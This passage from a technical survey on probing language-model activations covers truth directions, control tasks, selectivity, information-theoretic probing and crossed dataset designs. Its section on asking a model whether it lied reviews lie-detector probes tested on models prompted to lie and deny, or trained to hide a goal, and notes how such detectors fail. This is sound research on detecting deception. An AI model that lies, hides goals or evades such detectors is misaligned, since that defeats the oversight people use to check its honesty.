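Adding context might change the truth direction itself, in which case a fixed probe could miss a signal that is still there. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they told the model either to support it or to refute it, with and without a passage of context. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to write. The truth vector for statement $k$ is the difference between the activation for the true reply and the one for the false reply:

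$$v_k = a_{k,\text{true}} - a_{k,\text{false}}.$$

They then compared the vector with context, $v_{k,c}$, to the one without, $v_{k,nc}$, by measuring the angle between them,

$$\theta_k = \arccos\frac{v_{k,c}\cdot v_{k,nc}}{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert\,\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert},$$

and how much longer or shorter the vector became.

The two vectors were almost perpendicular in the early layers. The angle between them was smallest around layer 15 in the two larger models, Llama and Mistral, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones, Qwen and SmolLM. It then levelled off or grew again, and it never reached zero. Context usually lengthened the vector in the middle layers. In the final layer, context still lengthened it for Llama on seven of eight datasets, but results for the other models were mixed.

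Adarsh and colleagues compared the relevant passages with five kinds of random context: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages belonging to other statements in the same dataset. For political fact-checks, the relevant passage rotated the final-layer vector 12 to 14 degrees more than random context did in Llama, and 18 to 21 degrees more in Mistral. For legal texts about companies, random context caused more rotation in Llama. In Qwen, relevant context caused significantly more rotation in only 4 of 40 comparisons. In SmolLM, the difference was mostly in the vector's length, which relevant context increased significantly more in 39 of 40 comparisons. Passages that contradicted what the models already knew had the most consistent effect, causing 13 to 22 degrees more rotation than random context in Llama.

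Relevance matters more clearly here than it did for Schouten and colleagues' first probe, but it is less clear that the measurements concern truth. Let $d$ be the activation when the model is about to support a statement minus the activation when it is about to refute it. If the statement is true, $v_k = d$, and if it is false, $v_k = -d$. The label is the same with and without context, so changing it flips both vectors and leaves their lengths and the angle between them unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues would therefore have found exactly the same angles and lengths if every truth label in their datasets had been wrong. They measured how context changes $d$, which may reflect whether the model represents the statement as true but certainly reflects the instruction in the prompt.

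Even so, the results are a reason to be careful about reusing probes. If context rotates the direction that separates two kinds of reply, a probe trained on single sentences may do worse on longer texts even though the signal is still present.

### Asking the model whether it lied

Lie detection already includes a practical version of the two-sentence problem. Some detectors follow a model's answer with a question such as "Did you lie?" and read the model's activations at its "Yes" or "No" reply. The target sentence is the original answer, but the reading position is in a later turn. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes that read various positions, including the last token of a statement, the marker that ends the model's turn and the reply to a follow-up question. The paper is mainly about how such detectors fail, including by relying on spurious cues.

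Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a probe specifically for the model's reply to a follow-up question asking whether it had lied, whereas several earlier detectors had applied probes trained without a follow-up. They asked models which country a famous city is in, with a system prompt telling the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked the model whether it had lied and trained the probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No". They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly under neutral conditions and discarded cases in which an honest model falsely confessed.

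As a side effect of that last step, "Yes" appears in the training data only after a lie, while "No" can follow either a lie or an honest answer. Suppose half the lies end in a confession. Even without direct access to the original answer, a probe that detected only which word the model said would catch half the lies with no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 75 per cent.

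On a broad test of prompted lies, the probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.81. Only half of the lying prompts included an instruction to keep up the lie if challenged, so some of the probe's success may have come from plain confessions. The probe may also have picked up the instruction to lie, since it is in the system prompt and attention can carry it to the reply. On models trained to hide something, with no such instruction in the text, balanced accuracy fell to 0.65. When Cooney and colleagues instead used prompts to produce one of these hidden behaviours, the probe scored 0.85. They take this as a sign that the training caused the drop, but the result would also fit a probe that partly detects the instruction.

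The FIBS dataset of Hollinsworth and colleagues comes closer to separating these possibilities. It pairs honest and deceptive answers with honest and deceptive replies to the follow-up question, so a "No" can be a lie as well as a "Yes". If all four combinations are equally common, neither the word nor the honesty of the earlier answer predicts on its own whether the reply is false. As with the cities and countries, a linear probe can't get the label by adding the two, so it can succeed only if the model has already combined them. But some of the FIBS probes are small transformers, which could do the combining themselves.

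In many of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues write the reply in advance rather than letting the model choose. They run the probe once with "Yes" and once with "No" and subtract one score from the other, which removes any bias that the context adds to both. The probes read only the follow-up exchange, which is worded the same for every transcript in the comparison. Any difference in scores between transcripts from the same model must therefore come from information that attention carried into the exchange from earlier text. This rules out leakage from the words the probes read, but not from other features of the earlier conversation, such as its topic or an instruction to lie.

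They also compared the probes with a much simpler measure, the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the admitting and denying replies. On eight models trained to hide a goal, this measure had a median AUROC of 91.3 per cent, against 90.8 for their largest type of probe. In that test, the model's next-token probabilities provided much the same information as the probes.

Asking the model a follow-up question doesn't always improve lie detection. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the reply "Yes" were added before probing. With Llama models, this had no effect on one dataset, helped slightly on another and helped a lot on a third. With Qwen models, it made the detector slightly to moderately worse. If a signal about the earlier answer reaches the reply, how well a probe can read it seems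 to depend on the model and the dataset.

A probe can also track something other than truth when it is applied to a later turn. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a linear probe to tell correct from incorrect first answers, froze it, and applied it to the model's next answer after the user had replied. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer. It rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model got wrong twice. Tran concludes that the probe was tracking whether the model persisted with an answer, not whether the answer was true. The result held on new questions for this model, and Llama-3-8B's results partly supported it after Tran cleaned up that model's answers, but it didn't hold on new questions for four other models.

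### What a map of positions leaves open

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the truth of the Chicago sentence at every token of the city texts. Accuracy is at chance until "Canada", jumps there, drops over "The city of Hanoi is in", and rises again at the second full stop. Even if the dataset is free of leakage, at least three explanations fit this curve. An attention head may have copied the truth value directly from the first full stop to the second. Attention may instead have copied the names, and a feed-forward network at the second full stop may have compared them again. Or the truth value may have been present at the tokens in between, but in a direction that a linear probe could read less easily.

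The highest point on the curve also doesn't show which token the model relies on. If both full stops hold the signal, later tokens could get it from either one or from neither.

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) faced the same difficulty with models' answers to factual questions. A probe on an answer could succeed whether the truthfulness signal depended on information from the question or arose from the answer alone. To tell these cases apart, the experimenters blocked attention to the question's key words in 12 models and checked whether the probe's predictions changed. They found that the signal depended on the question in some answers and arose from the answer alone in others.

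## Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can memorise by giving it a second task that it can solve only by memorising.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the vector of each word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. The vectors came from ELMo, a 2018 language model with an input layer and two further layers that add context. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word $v$ in the vocabulary a random tag $C(v)$, which the word keeps wherever it appears:

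$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \big(C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T)\big).$$

The random tags were drawn at the same frequencies as the real ones. They don't depend on grammar, so a probe has to recognise each word and recall its tag to do well. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

The results for ELMo's first contextual layer, in per cent, were:

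| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The hidden layer adds a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the random one. Shrinking it to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real tags, so most of its capacity wasn't needed for them. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help. It randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better with random rules (93.0) than with real ones (92.3).

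Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe there uses word identity to guess the tag. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

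The larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. A truth probe would have to do the same kind of combining to match "Chicago" to "Canada".

### A control task for two sentences

To adapt the method to the running example, a researcher can keep the texts and activations and replace the labels. Each distinct target sentence gets a random label, "true" or "false", and keeps it regardless of which sentence follows. The probe still reads the activation at the second full stop.

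In ELMo, the probe read each word's vector at that word's own position. Here the probe reads at the second full stop, so it can recognise the target sentence only if attention has moved information about that sentence there, or if the second sentence reveals which target it follows. A control score reliably above chance on new pairings is therefore evidence of content movement if the researcher pairs the sentences at random, but not if the Hanoi sentence always follows the Chicago sentence, because the probe can then learn a label for Hanoi instead.

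Now take the earlier leakage example, in which nothing has moved and a probe scores 80 per cent by reading the truth of the second sentence. Suppose there are 24 target sentences, half of them true, each appearing with many different second sentences, and that the random labels happen to match the truth for 14 of the 24, 7 true and 7 false. (A match at least this good turns up in about 27 per cent of random draws.) The same cue then predicts the random labels with accuracy

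$$0.8 \times \tfrac{14}{24} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{10}{24} = 0.55.$$

Selectivity is 25 points, about the same as for the linear probe on ELMo, although no information has moved out of the first sentence. Subtracting control accuracy does not remove the leakage because randomising the labels also breaks their link with the second sentence, so the cue raises accuracy on the real task but not, except by chance, on the control task.

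Different sources of probe success should give the following patterns when the target sentences in the test also appear in training:

| What the probe relies on | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth of the second sentence | High | Near chance | High |
| The truth value of the first sentence, which has moved | High | Near chance | High |
| Recurring pairs of sentences, which it has memorised | High | High | Low |
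| Names from the first sentence, which identify it | High | High | Low |

The first two rows are identical, though they are the cases a researcher most needs to tell apart. Low selectivity doesn't rule out truth movement either, because a large probe can do well on both tasks if the truth value and traces of the names both reach the second full stop.

Testing on new target sentences makes the control useless. Let $s$ be the share of test texts whose target sentence also appears in training. A probe that memorises perfectly gets those right and guesses on the rest, so the best score it can expect on the control is

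$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}.$$

If the researcher holds out every target sentence, $s = 0$ and the expected control score is 50 per cent for a probe of any size. Selectivity is then the real accuracy minus 50, which rises to 30 points in the leakage example. Holding out sentences is good practice because it removes the benefit of memorising them, but it also means the control task measures nothing. An informative control assigns random labels to something that appears in both training and test, such as the country or the second sentence. Giving each country a random label, for instance, would measure how easily the probe can learn that "Canada" means "false".

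The 2024 survey *Language Models as Models of Language* describes control tasks as a way to tell whether a probe extracts linguistic structure or reconstructs it from "spurious cues". Control tasks can do this for cues tied to individual items, such as a word's identity, because selectivity tests for memorisation. They don't rule out a probe's use of a neighbouring sentence's truth, since that cue works across items without memorisation.

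### Controls that preserve a suspected cue

A different kind of control leaves the suspected cue in place. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the activation at each token of a model's written reasoning, inserted it into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. A linear probe then predicted that outcome from the activation, on questions it hadn't seen. They needed a control because activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so the probe could do well just by detecting a token's position.

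Their *origin control* gives all activations at a given position in the reasoning the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by recognising the position. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomises which questions succeed there. The table gives average AUROC over 25 reasoning tasks, with selectivity as the difference in AUROC.

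| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The first comparison shows that the probe's average performance does not come only from recognising positions and learning an arbitrary label for each. The second shows that the different success rates of early and late positions do not fully explain it either, since the control preserves those differences. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 probes, though only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement, where the probe was close to chance. Neither control rules out a probe that detects easy questions. Shuffling breaks the link between a question and its outcomes, so any benefit from recognising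 an easy question would count towards selectivity.

In the city texts, the position of the second full stop could be a cue to the label. If "United States" takes up more tokens than "Canada" and appears more often in true sentences, the second full stop would tend to come later after a true target sentence. Shuffling the labels only among texts whose second full stop falls at the same token number would keep this cue in the control.

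The same idea can be used to detect leakage in the earlier example. The researcher shuffles the target sentences' labels among texts whose second sentences have the same truth value. The second sentence still agrees with the label in 80 per cent of texts, so a probe that relies on it scores 80 per cent on both the real and the shuffled labels, and its selectivity is zero. A probe that also had access to the first sentence's truth value might score 95 per cent on the real labels and 80 per cent on the shuffled ones. The researcher has to identify the cue before designing this control.

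Another option is to train the control probe on a meaningful but unrelated property. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 language models to see whether those with better syntax probes also judged grammar better. Their control probe estimated the distance between pairs of words with the same part of speech in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignore context. On one test of irregular word forms, the control probe's score correlated strongly with the models' performance, even though its task involved no syntax. Models with better activations in general may do better on both the probe's task and the test, so a correlation between probe accuracy and behaviour doesn't show that the probed property explains the behaviour.

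### Is memorisation the probe's fault?

Hewitt and Liang assume that a probe's score on a control task comes from the probe itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a counterexample. Instead of a separate classifier, they trained a short sequence of vectors to put in front of the text, so that GPT-2's next-token prediction gave the label. This method scored 94.28 per cent on part-of-speech tags and 74.48 on random tags, a selectivity of 19.80. A linear probe scored 89.56 and 48.75, a selectivity of 40.81. But when they reset GPT-2's weights to random values, the prompting method's score on the random tags fell to 7.66 per cent, barely above the score from always guessing the most common tag.

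So a control score depends on the model as well as the probe. Prompting runs through the whole network, and its vectors may have trouble steering a random one. That could explain why prompting's scores fell on a random network, but scores also fell for the two ordinary probes in the study. In the city example, a high control score could come from a model that keeps earlier sentences easy to identify, rather than from an oversized probe.

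Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising memorisation at all. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $Y$ and an activation $R$, which is how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and $H_q$ is the probe's average log loss. A better probe gives a tighter lower bound, so on this view researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore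 favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

The problem with this position appears at the second full stop. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that different texts have different vectors there, and the words of the Chicago sentence determine whether it is true. If true and false sentences are equally common, $I(Y;R)$ is therefore one full bit, whether or not the model represents truth. Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude that the vectors of BERT, the model they studied, contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original sentence, so a perfect probe would reveal only facts about language. They recommend studying *ease of extraction* instead.

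Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure it. Imagine that two people both have the activations and one must send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. In the *online code*, the sender splits the data into blocks $D_1, \dots, D_S$ and transmits the labels of the first block uncompressed. Both people train the same probe on them and use its predictions to compress the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If there are $K$ possible labels, $|D_1|$ examples in the first block, and $q_b$ is the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$, the total length is

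$$L_{\text{online}} = |D_1|\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_b(y \mid x)}.$$

Labels that a probe can learn from a few examples have a short code. The *variational code* instead charges for describing the probe, through a distribution $\beta$ over its weights and an agreed prior $\alpha$, and then for the labels:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{i}\log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

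*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still presents these as the two standard methods for neural networks.

Voita and Titov tried both on Hewitt and Liang's task. At ELMo's input layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), but the random tags needed a much longer online code (302 kilobits against 173). The real tags took 96 kilobits at the first contextual layer and 115 at the second, so description length favours the first, whereas selectivity favoured the second.

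Description length doesn't solve the leakage problem, however, because a leaked cue can be very easy to extract. Once a probe has learned the cue in the city example, encoding each real label takes about 0.72 bits instead of 1, while encoding a random label still takes about 0.99.

### Subtracting what a baseline explains

Pimentel and colleagues' own replacement for control tasks is a *control function* $c$, which strips the activation down to information the researcher regards as uninteresting. The *gain* is what the full activation adds:

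$$G = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)) = I(Y;R \mid c(R)).$$

In their experiments, $c$ replaced each contextual vector with a context-free vector for the same word. For English parts of speech, BERT's estimated gain over fastText word vectors was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the total uncertainty about the tag. In six of eleven languages the estimate was zero or negative. The true gain can't be negative, so the estimates had some error.

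Suppose $c$ keeps only the second sentence of a city text, and this sentence predicts the label only through its truth value. If the two sentences have the same truth value 80 per cent of the time, the second provides 0.28 bits about the first, which leaves a gain of 0.72 bits. But a perfect probe would find this gain in any model whose activations identify the text. To learn about the model, we have to limit what the probe can compute.

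Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, do this by fixing a family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as linear ones, and measuring the uncertainty that the best member leaves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big].$$

They then train one probe on a baseline $B$ together with the activation $\phi(X)$, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activation. The conditional score is

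$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \text{Perf}([B;0]).$$

The more common comparison, $\text{Perf}(\phi(X)) - \text{Perf}(B)$, can mislead when the activation and the baseline contain different information about the answer. An activation that encoded only the unusual uses of words would score lower on part-of-speech tagging than the words themselves, because most words have a predictable part of speech. Conditional probing would still measure what the activation adds for the unusual uses.

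The common comparison measured 0.20 bits of information about fine-grained parts of speech in ELMo's first layer and 0.16 in its second. Conditioning on the input layer changed these to 0.21 and 0.20, narrowing the first layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.01. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity was distorting the comparison, but it does not support reversing the ranking.

In the leakage example, the natural baseline is the second sentence's truth value. If no information has moved, both probes score 80 per cent and the difference is zero. A researcher could also add vectors for "Chicago" and "Canada" to the baseline, so that the difference excludes any accuracy a linear probe gains because "Canada" usually goes with a false label. As with shuffling, this method only removes cues that someone has included in the baseline.

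*Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that ordinary probes can mislead when researchers don't control for correlated features, and proposes reconstructing activations from features instead. This can help because, under the earlier equation $x = y\,t + z\,s + \text{noise}$, regressing $x$ on both sentences' truth values estimates $t$ and $s$ separately. When no information has moved, the estimate of $t$ is close to zero given enough data, whereas the difference of means for the first sentence's label is $0.6\,s$. The regression fails if the labels always agree, and the researcher must still specify the second feature.

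### What a linear probe can combine

The first section argued that a linear probe can't compute whether a city matches a country if the activation is just a city part plus a country part. Simple probes therefore seem to guard against mistaking content movement for truth movement, as long as the two parts are strictly additive.

In the four-sentence example, if Chicago and the United States are coded as 0 and Toronto and Canada as 1, a sentence is false when exactly one of its two values is 1. This function is the *exclusive or*, or XOR, and a linear probe can't compute it from the two values alone. Yet the online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could recover XORs of seemingly unrelated features almost perfectly. In one test, each text ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". A linear probe could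 detect whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" was present, though this information is of little use to the model.

A small interaction between the features would be enough. Let the activation for city $i$ and country $j$ be

$$x_{ij} = c_i + k_j + m_{ij},$$

where $m_{ij}$ depends on the particular pair. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the scores of the two true sentences minus those of the two false ones come to

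$$w\cdot(x_{11}+x_{22}-x_{12}-x_{21}) = w\cdot(m_{11}+m_{22}-m_{12}-m_{21}).$$

The city and country parts cancel, so the result is zero without an interaction, as argued earlier. If there is even a slight interaction, training can find a $w$ that amplifies it, as long as the noise is small enough.

One reply to the post suggests how interactions could arise by accident. If the same attention head helps bring both features to a token, it may carry less of one when the other is present. Another reply suggests that models compute many combinations early because any of them might be needed later. High dimension alone doesn't seem to be enough to make XORs readable, since one of them stopped being readable when the post's author shuffled the model's weights.

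*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) works through an example of such a by-product. A small network learned to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, of which only three were active at a time. For any two inputs, its neurons fell into four groups that responded differently to the four possible combinations. Adding and subtracting the groups' responses gives AND, but other weights on the same groups give any function of the two inputs, including XOR. On Newgas's approximate figures, the weights for reading XOR add up to twice those for reading a single input, and larger weights also amplify noise. A penalty on large weights should therefore push a probe towards single features when these predict the label. In a balanced city dataset, no single name predicts the label, so the probe has to use the combination.

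XORs can also affect a probe when the second sentence's truth value never varies in training. If the second sentence is always true, "the first sentence is true" and "the two sentences agree" are the same label, and a probe may learn some mixture of the two. When the second sentence is false, the agreement part then pushes the probe toward the wrong label. According to the discussion of the post, probes usually generalise better than this would suggest, probably because basic features vary more strongly in the activations than XORs do. A crossed design removes the ambiguity by varying the truth of each sentence independently.

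A linear probe with high selectivity could therefore still be matching "Chicago" to "Canada" itself. Testing it on cities and countries absent from its training data makes this less likely, because it couldn't learn that Lagos is in Nigeria from accidental interactions between familiar names. If it still succeeds, that fact must have come from the model. Even then, the model may have compared the names only at the second full stop, as the one-layer toy model did at "Hanoi", in which case the first sentence's content moved without its truth value.

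## Datasets and baselines that remove correlated cues

Shuffled labels and conditional baselines measure how much a cue already in the data contributes. A researcher who builds the dataset can instead stop the cue from predicting the label.

### How much accuracy leakage can produce

Suppose no information has left the first sentence of the city texts. The two sentences agree in truth value with probability $a$, and a probe at the second full stop detects the second sentence's truth correctly with probability $r$. If it gives that as its answer about the first sentence, it is right when the sentences agree and its reading is correct, and also when they disagree and its reading is wrong. Provided that reading errors are equally common in both kinds of text, its accuracy is

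$$A = ar + (1-a)(1-r) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2a-1)(2r-1).$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $r = 0.95$, this is $0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77$. With $a = 0.5$, it is 0.5, however accurate the probe is on the second sentence.

Splitting the test set by whether the two sentences agree reveals the problem. When $a = 0.8$, they agree in 800 of 1,000 texts and disagree in 200.

| Texts | Leakage only, $r = 0.95$ | A probe that reads the first sentence's truth, 90% accurate |
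|---|---|---|
| Sentences agree (800) | 95% | 90% |
| Sentences disagree (200) | 5% | 90% |
| All (1,000) | 77% | 90% |

Real probes may fall between these columns, because a probe trained on correlated texts scores better in training if it uses both signals. In the earlier equation $x = y\,t + z\,s + \text{noise}$, let $t$ and $s$ be perpendicular and equally long, so that both truth values are present at the second full stop. The difference of means at $a = 0.8$ is $t + 0.6\,s$. With moderate noise, this probe gets 95 per cent of agreeing texts right but only 66 per cent of disagreeing ones. A probe trained on the same signals at $a = 0.5$ gets 88 per cent right in both. The overall scores are almost the same (89 and 88 per cent), so the average doesn't show which probe relies on the wrong sentence.

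If the first sentence's signal were weaker, the probe trained on correlated texts would misclassify most of the disagreeing texts, even though the signal was still present. A low score on disagreeing texts therefore shows that a probe depends on the second sentence. To find out whether the first sentence's truth is also present, the researcher has to train a new probe on balanced data.

In the paired English sentences that Ravfogel and colleagues used for training, $a = 1$, so the formula reduces to $A = r$ and there are no disagreeing pairs to check.

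### Building a crossed design

The basic crossed design has four kinds of text in equal numbers:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | The city of Chicago is in the United States. The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam. |
| True | False | The city of Chicago is in the United States. The city of Hanoi is in Peru. |
| False | True | The city of Chicago is in Canada. The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam. |
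| False | False | The city of Chicago is in Canada. The city of Hanoi is in Peru. |

The counts need to be equal in both the training and test sets. Drawing the truth values at random is less reliable in small datasets because, with 200 texts, the agreement rate typically differs from 50 per cent by three or four percentage points. Each first sentence should also appear with many second sentences, both true and false, so that recognising the second sentence doesn't reveal the label.

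The words inside the target sentence also need to be balanced. If Chicago and Toronto each appear equally often with the United States and Canada, no single name predicts the label. Jayabahu balanced a task this way to test whether a probe was merely reading a bit stated in the prompt. The new prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. The bit depended on both which queue was longer and the direction of the rule, so neither fact alone predicted it. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B model, probes were at chance through layer 16 and later reached an AUROC of 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4 in a reward-trained version of the same model. The delay is evidence that the model had to compute the answer. A similar delay at the second full stop would be harder to interpret, because the model could have computed the truth at the first full stop and only later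 moved it to the second.

Negation is another way to separate words from truth. "The city of Chicago is not in Canada" is true, but it has the same two names as the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Crossing truth value with the presence of "not" gives four kinds of sentence, so every city–country pair can appear in both true and false sentences.

Training on affirmative sentences alone can produce a probe that fails on negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned 70B model. The paper attributes this to more capable models representing truth more consistently. But it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success,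 and a score barely above 0.5 is weak evidence that a model uses one direction for both kinds of sentence. Jayabahu cites an earlier finding by Bürger and colleagues that training on affirmative statements alone gave a mixture of a general truth direction and one that depended on negation, and that adding negated statements separated the two.

Negated copies also cause a problem when the data is split into training and test sets. If "Chicago is in Canada" is in the training set with the label "false", a probe that has memorised the pair will give the wrong answer for "Chicago is not in Canada" in the test set. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the text of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without a language model. A classifier trained on the affirmative city statements scored 35 per cent on the negated ones, because it had memorised city–country pairs whose labels were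 now reversed. The published truth probe for Llama-2-70B scored 37 per cent on the same transfer. That score could come from memorised pairs or from a direction that reverses under negation, and it isn't enough on its own to tell which. Keeping each statement and its negation on the same side of the split avoids the problem.

Researchers should also hold out whole cities, countries and sentence templates. Jayabahu fitted a probe on two of the four templates in the queue task and tested it, without further training, on the other two. Its AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 onward. This rules out a probe that depends on the exact wording of its training prompts, although all four templates required the same comparison.

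### Does the probe track one particular sentence?

Balancing the truth values of two sentences does not remove the general reliability signal, which can show that something earlier was false without showing what. Testing for this signal requires at least three sentences whose truth values vary independently, with the probe applied at the third full stop.

The most direct test changes one country at a time. If a probe predicts the truth of the first sentence, making that sentence false should change the probe's score a lot, and making the second sentence false should hardly change it. If both edits lower the score equally, the probe is tracking the number of false sentences. Swapping one wrong country for another shouldn't change the score.

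The researcher can also test only on texts in which exactly one of the first two sentences is false. In these texts, "the first sentence is true" and "the second sentence is true" are opposite labels, so any probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1. A probe that tracks whether the first sentence is true will score near 1 on the first label and near 0 on the second, while a probe that counts false sentences will score 0.5 on both.

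The test needs a separate probe for each sentence, and both must succeed, because one probe could pass by detecting a warning signal that fades with distance. A false second sentence would raise such a signal more than a false first one, so a linear probe trained to detect a false second sentence would do very well on these texts. A probe trained in the same way for the first sentence would get them backwards.

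### What the words alone predict

A researcher can first check whether the wording of the statements gives away the answer. Garg did this with classifiers that used short sequences of letters and words. On held-out statements from the same dataset, they scored 46 per cent for city statements and 45 per cent for negated city statements, both close to chance, but 99 per cent for statements that one number is larger than another. A truth probe's high score on the number statements therefore provides almost no evidence about the model.

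In conversations, wording can account for nearly all of a probe's accuracy. Garg compared text classifiers with published probes for the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of Llama-2-Chat's users. The classifiers scored between 92 and 98 per cent, and the best published probes between 94 and 98. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with those attributes, so the text contained clues to them by design. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users, but this comparison can't show that it does.

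Transfer to a new topic is a better test, because wording cues learned on one topic rarely help on another. A text classifier trained on number comparisons scored 49 per cent on Spanish–English translations, while the published truth probes for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models scored 97 per cent. Reversed cues are an exception. A classifier trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements got every answer wrong, because it had learned which numbers went with "true" and the new wording reversed the labels.

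However, a two-sentence dataset can still contain correlated cues even if a text classifier scores at chance on it. The wording of "The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam" doesn't reveal that the sentence is true, so a classifier without geographical information can't use its truth as a cue. The language model has that information, and its activations may encode whether the sentence is true. The text classifier would therefore miss the formula's 77 per cent leakage.

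A better baseline removes the first sentence, runs the model on the second sentence alone, and trains a probe at the second sentence's full stop to predict the removed sentence's label. Any success must come from the second sentence. In a crossed design, this probe should perform at chance on new texts.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) states a similar condition for testing whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. Someone who has only the text of each question should do no better than chance at telling the suspected questions from the comparison set. Truth datasets can't meet this condition as stated, since a reader who knows geography can tell true sentences from false ones. But the condition can apply to everything outside the target sentence, and the baseline with that sentence removed checks whether it holds there.

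Braun's results also show why it is better to remove a cue from the data than to subtract its effect afterwards, which relies on an estimate. Braun repeated the subtraction with different data splits in four audits of deliberately contaminated models, and the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance results used to judge significance. Allowing for that variation raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

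The same difficulty affects scores that measure how much of the gap between a text classifier's score and a perfect score a probe closes. Garg subtracts the text classifier's score from the probe's and divides by that gap. If the text classifier scores 77 per cent and the probe scores 90, the probe has closed $0.13/0.23$, or 57 per cent, of the gap. With a baseline of 97 per cent, the gap is only three points, so each additional point the probe scores closes a third of it. Lowering the baseline to 50 per cent, as a crossed design does, widens the gap to 50 points and makes an effect easier to measure.

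### Probing before the target sentence

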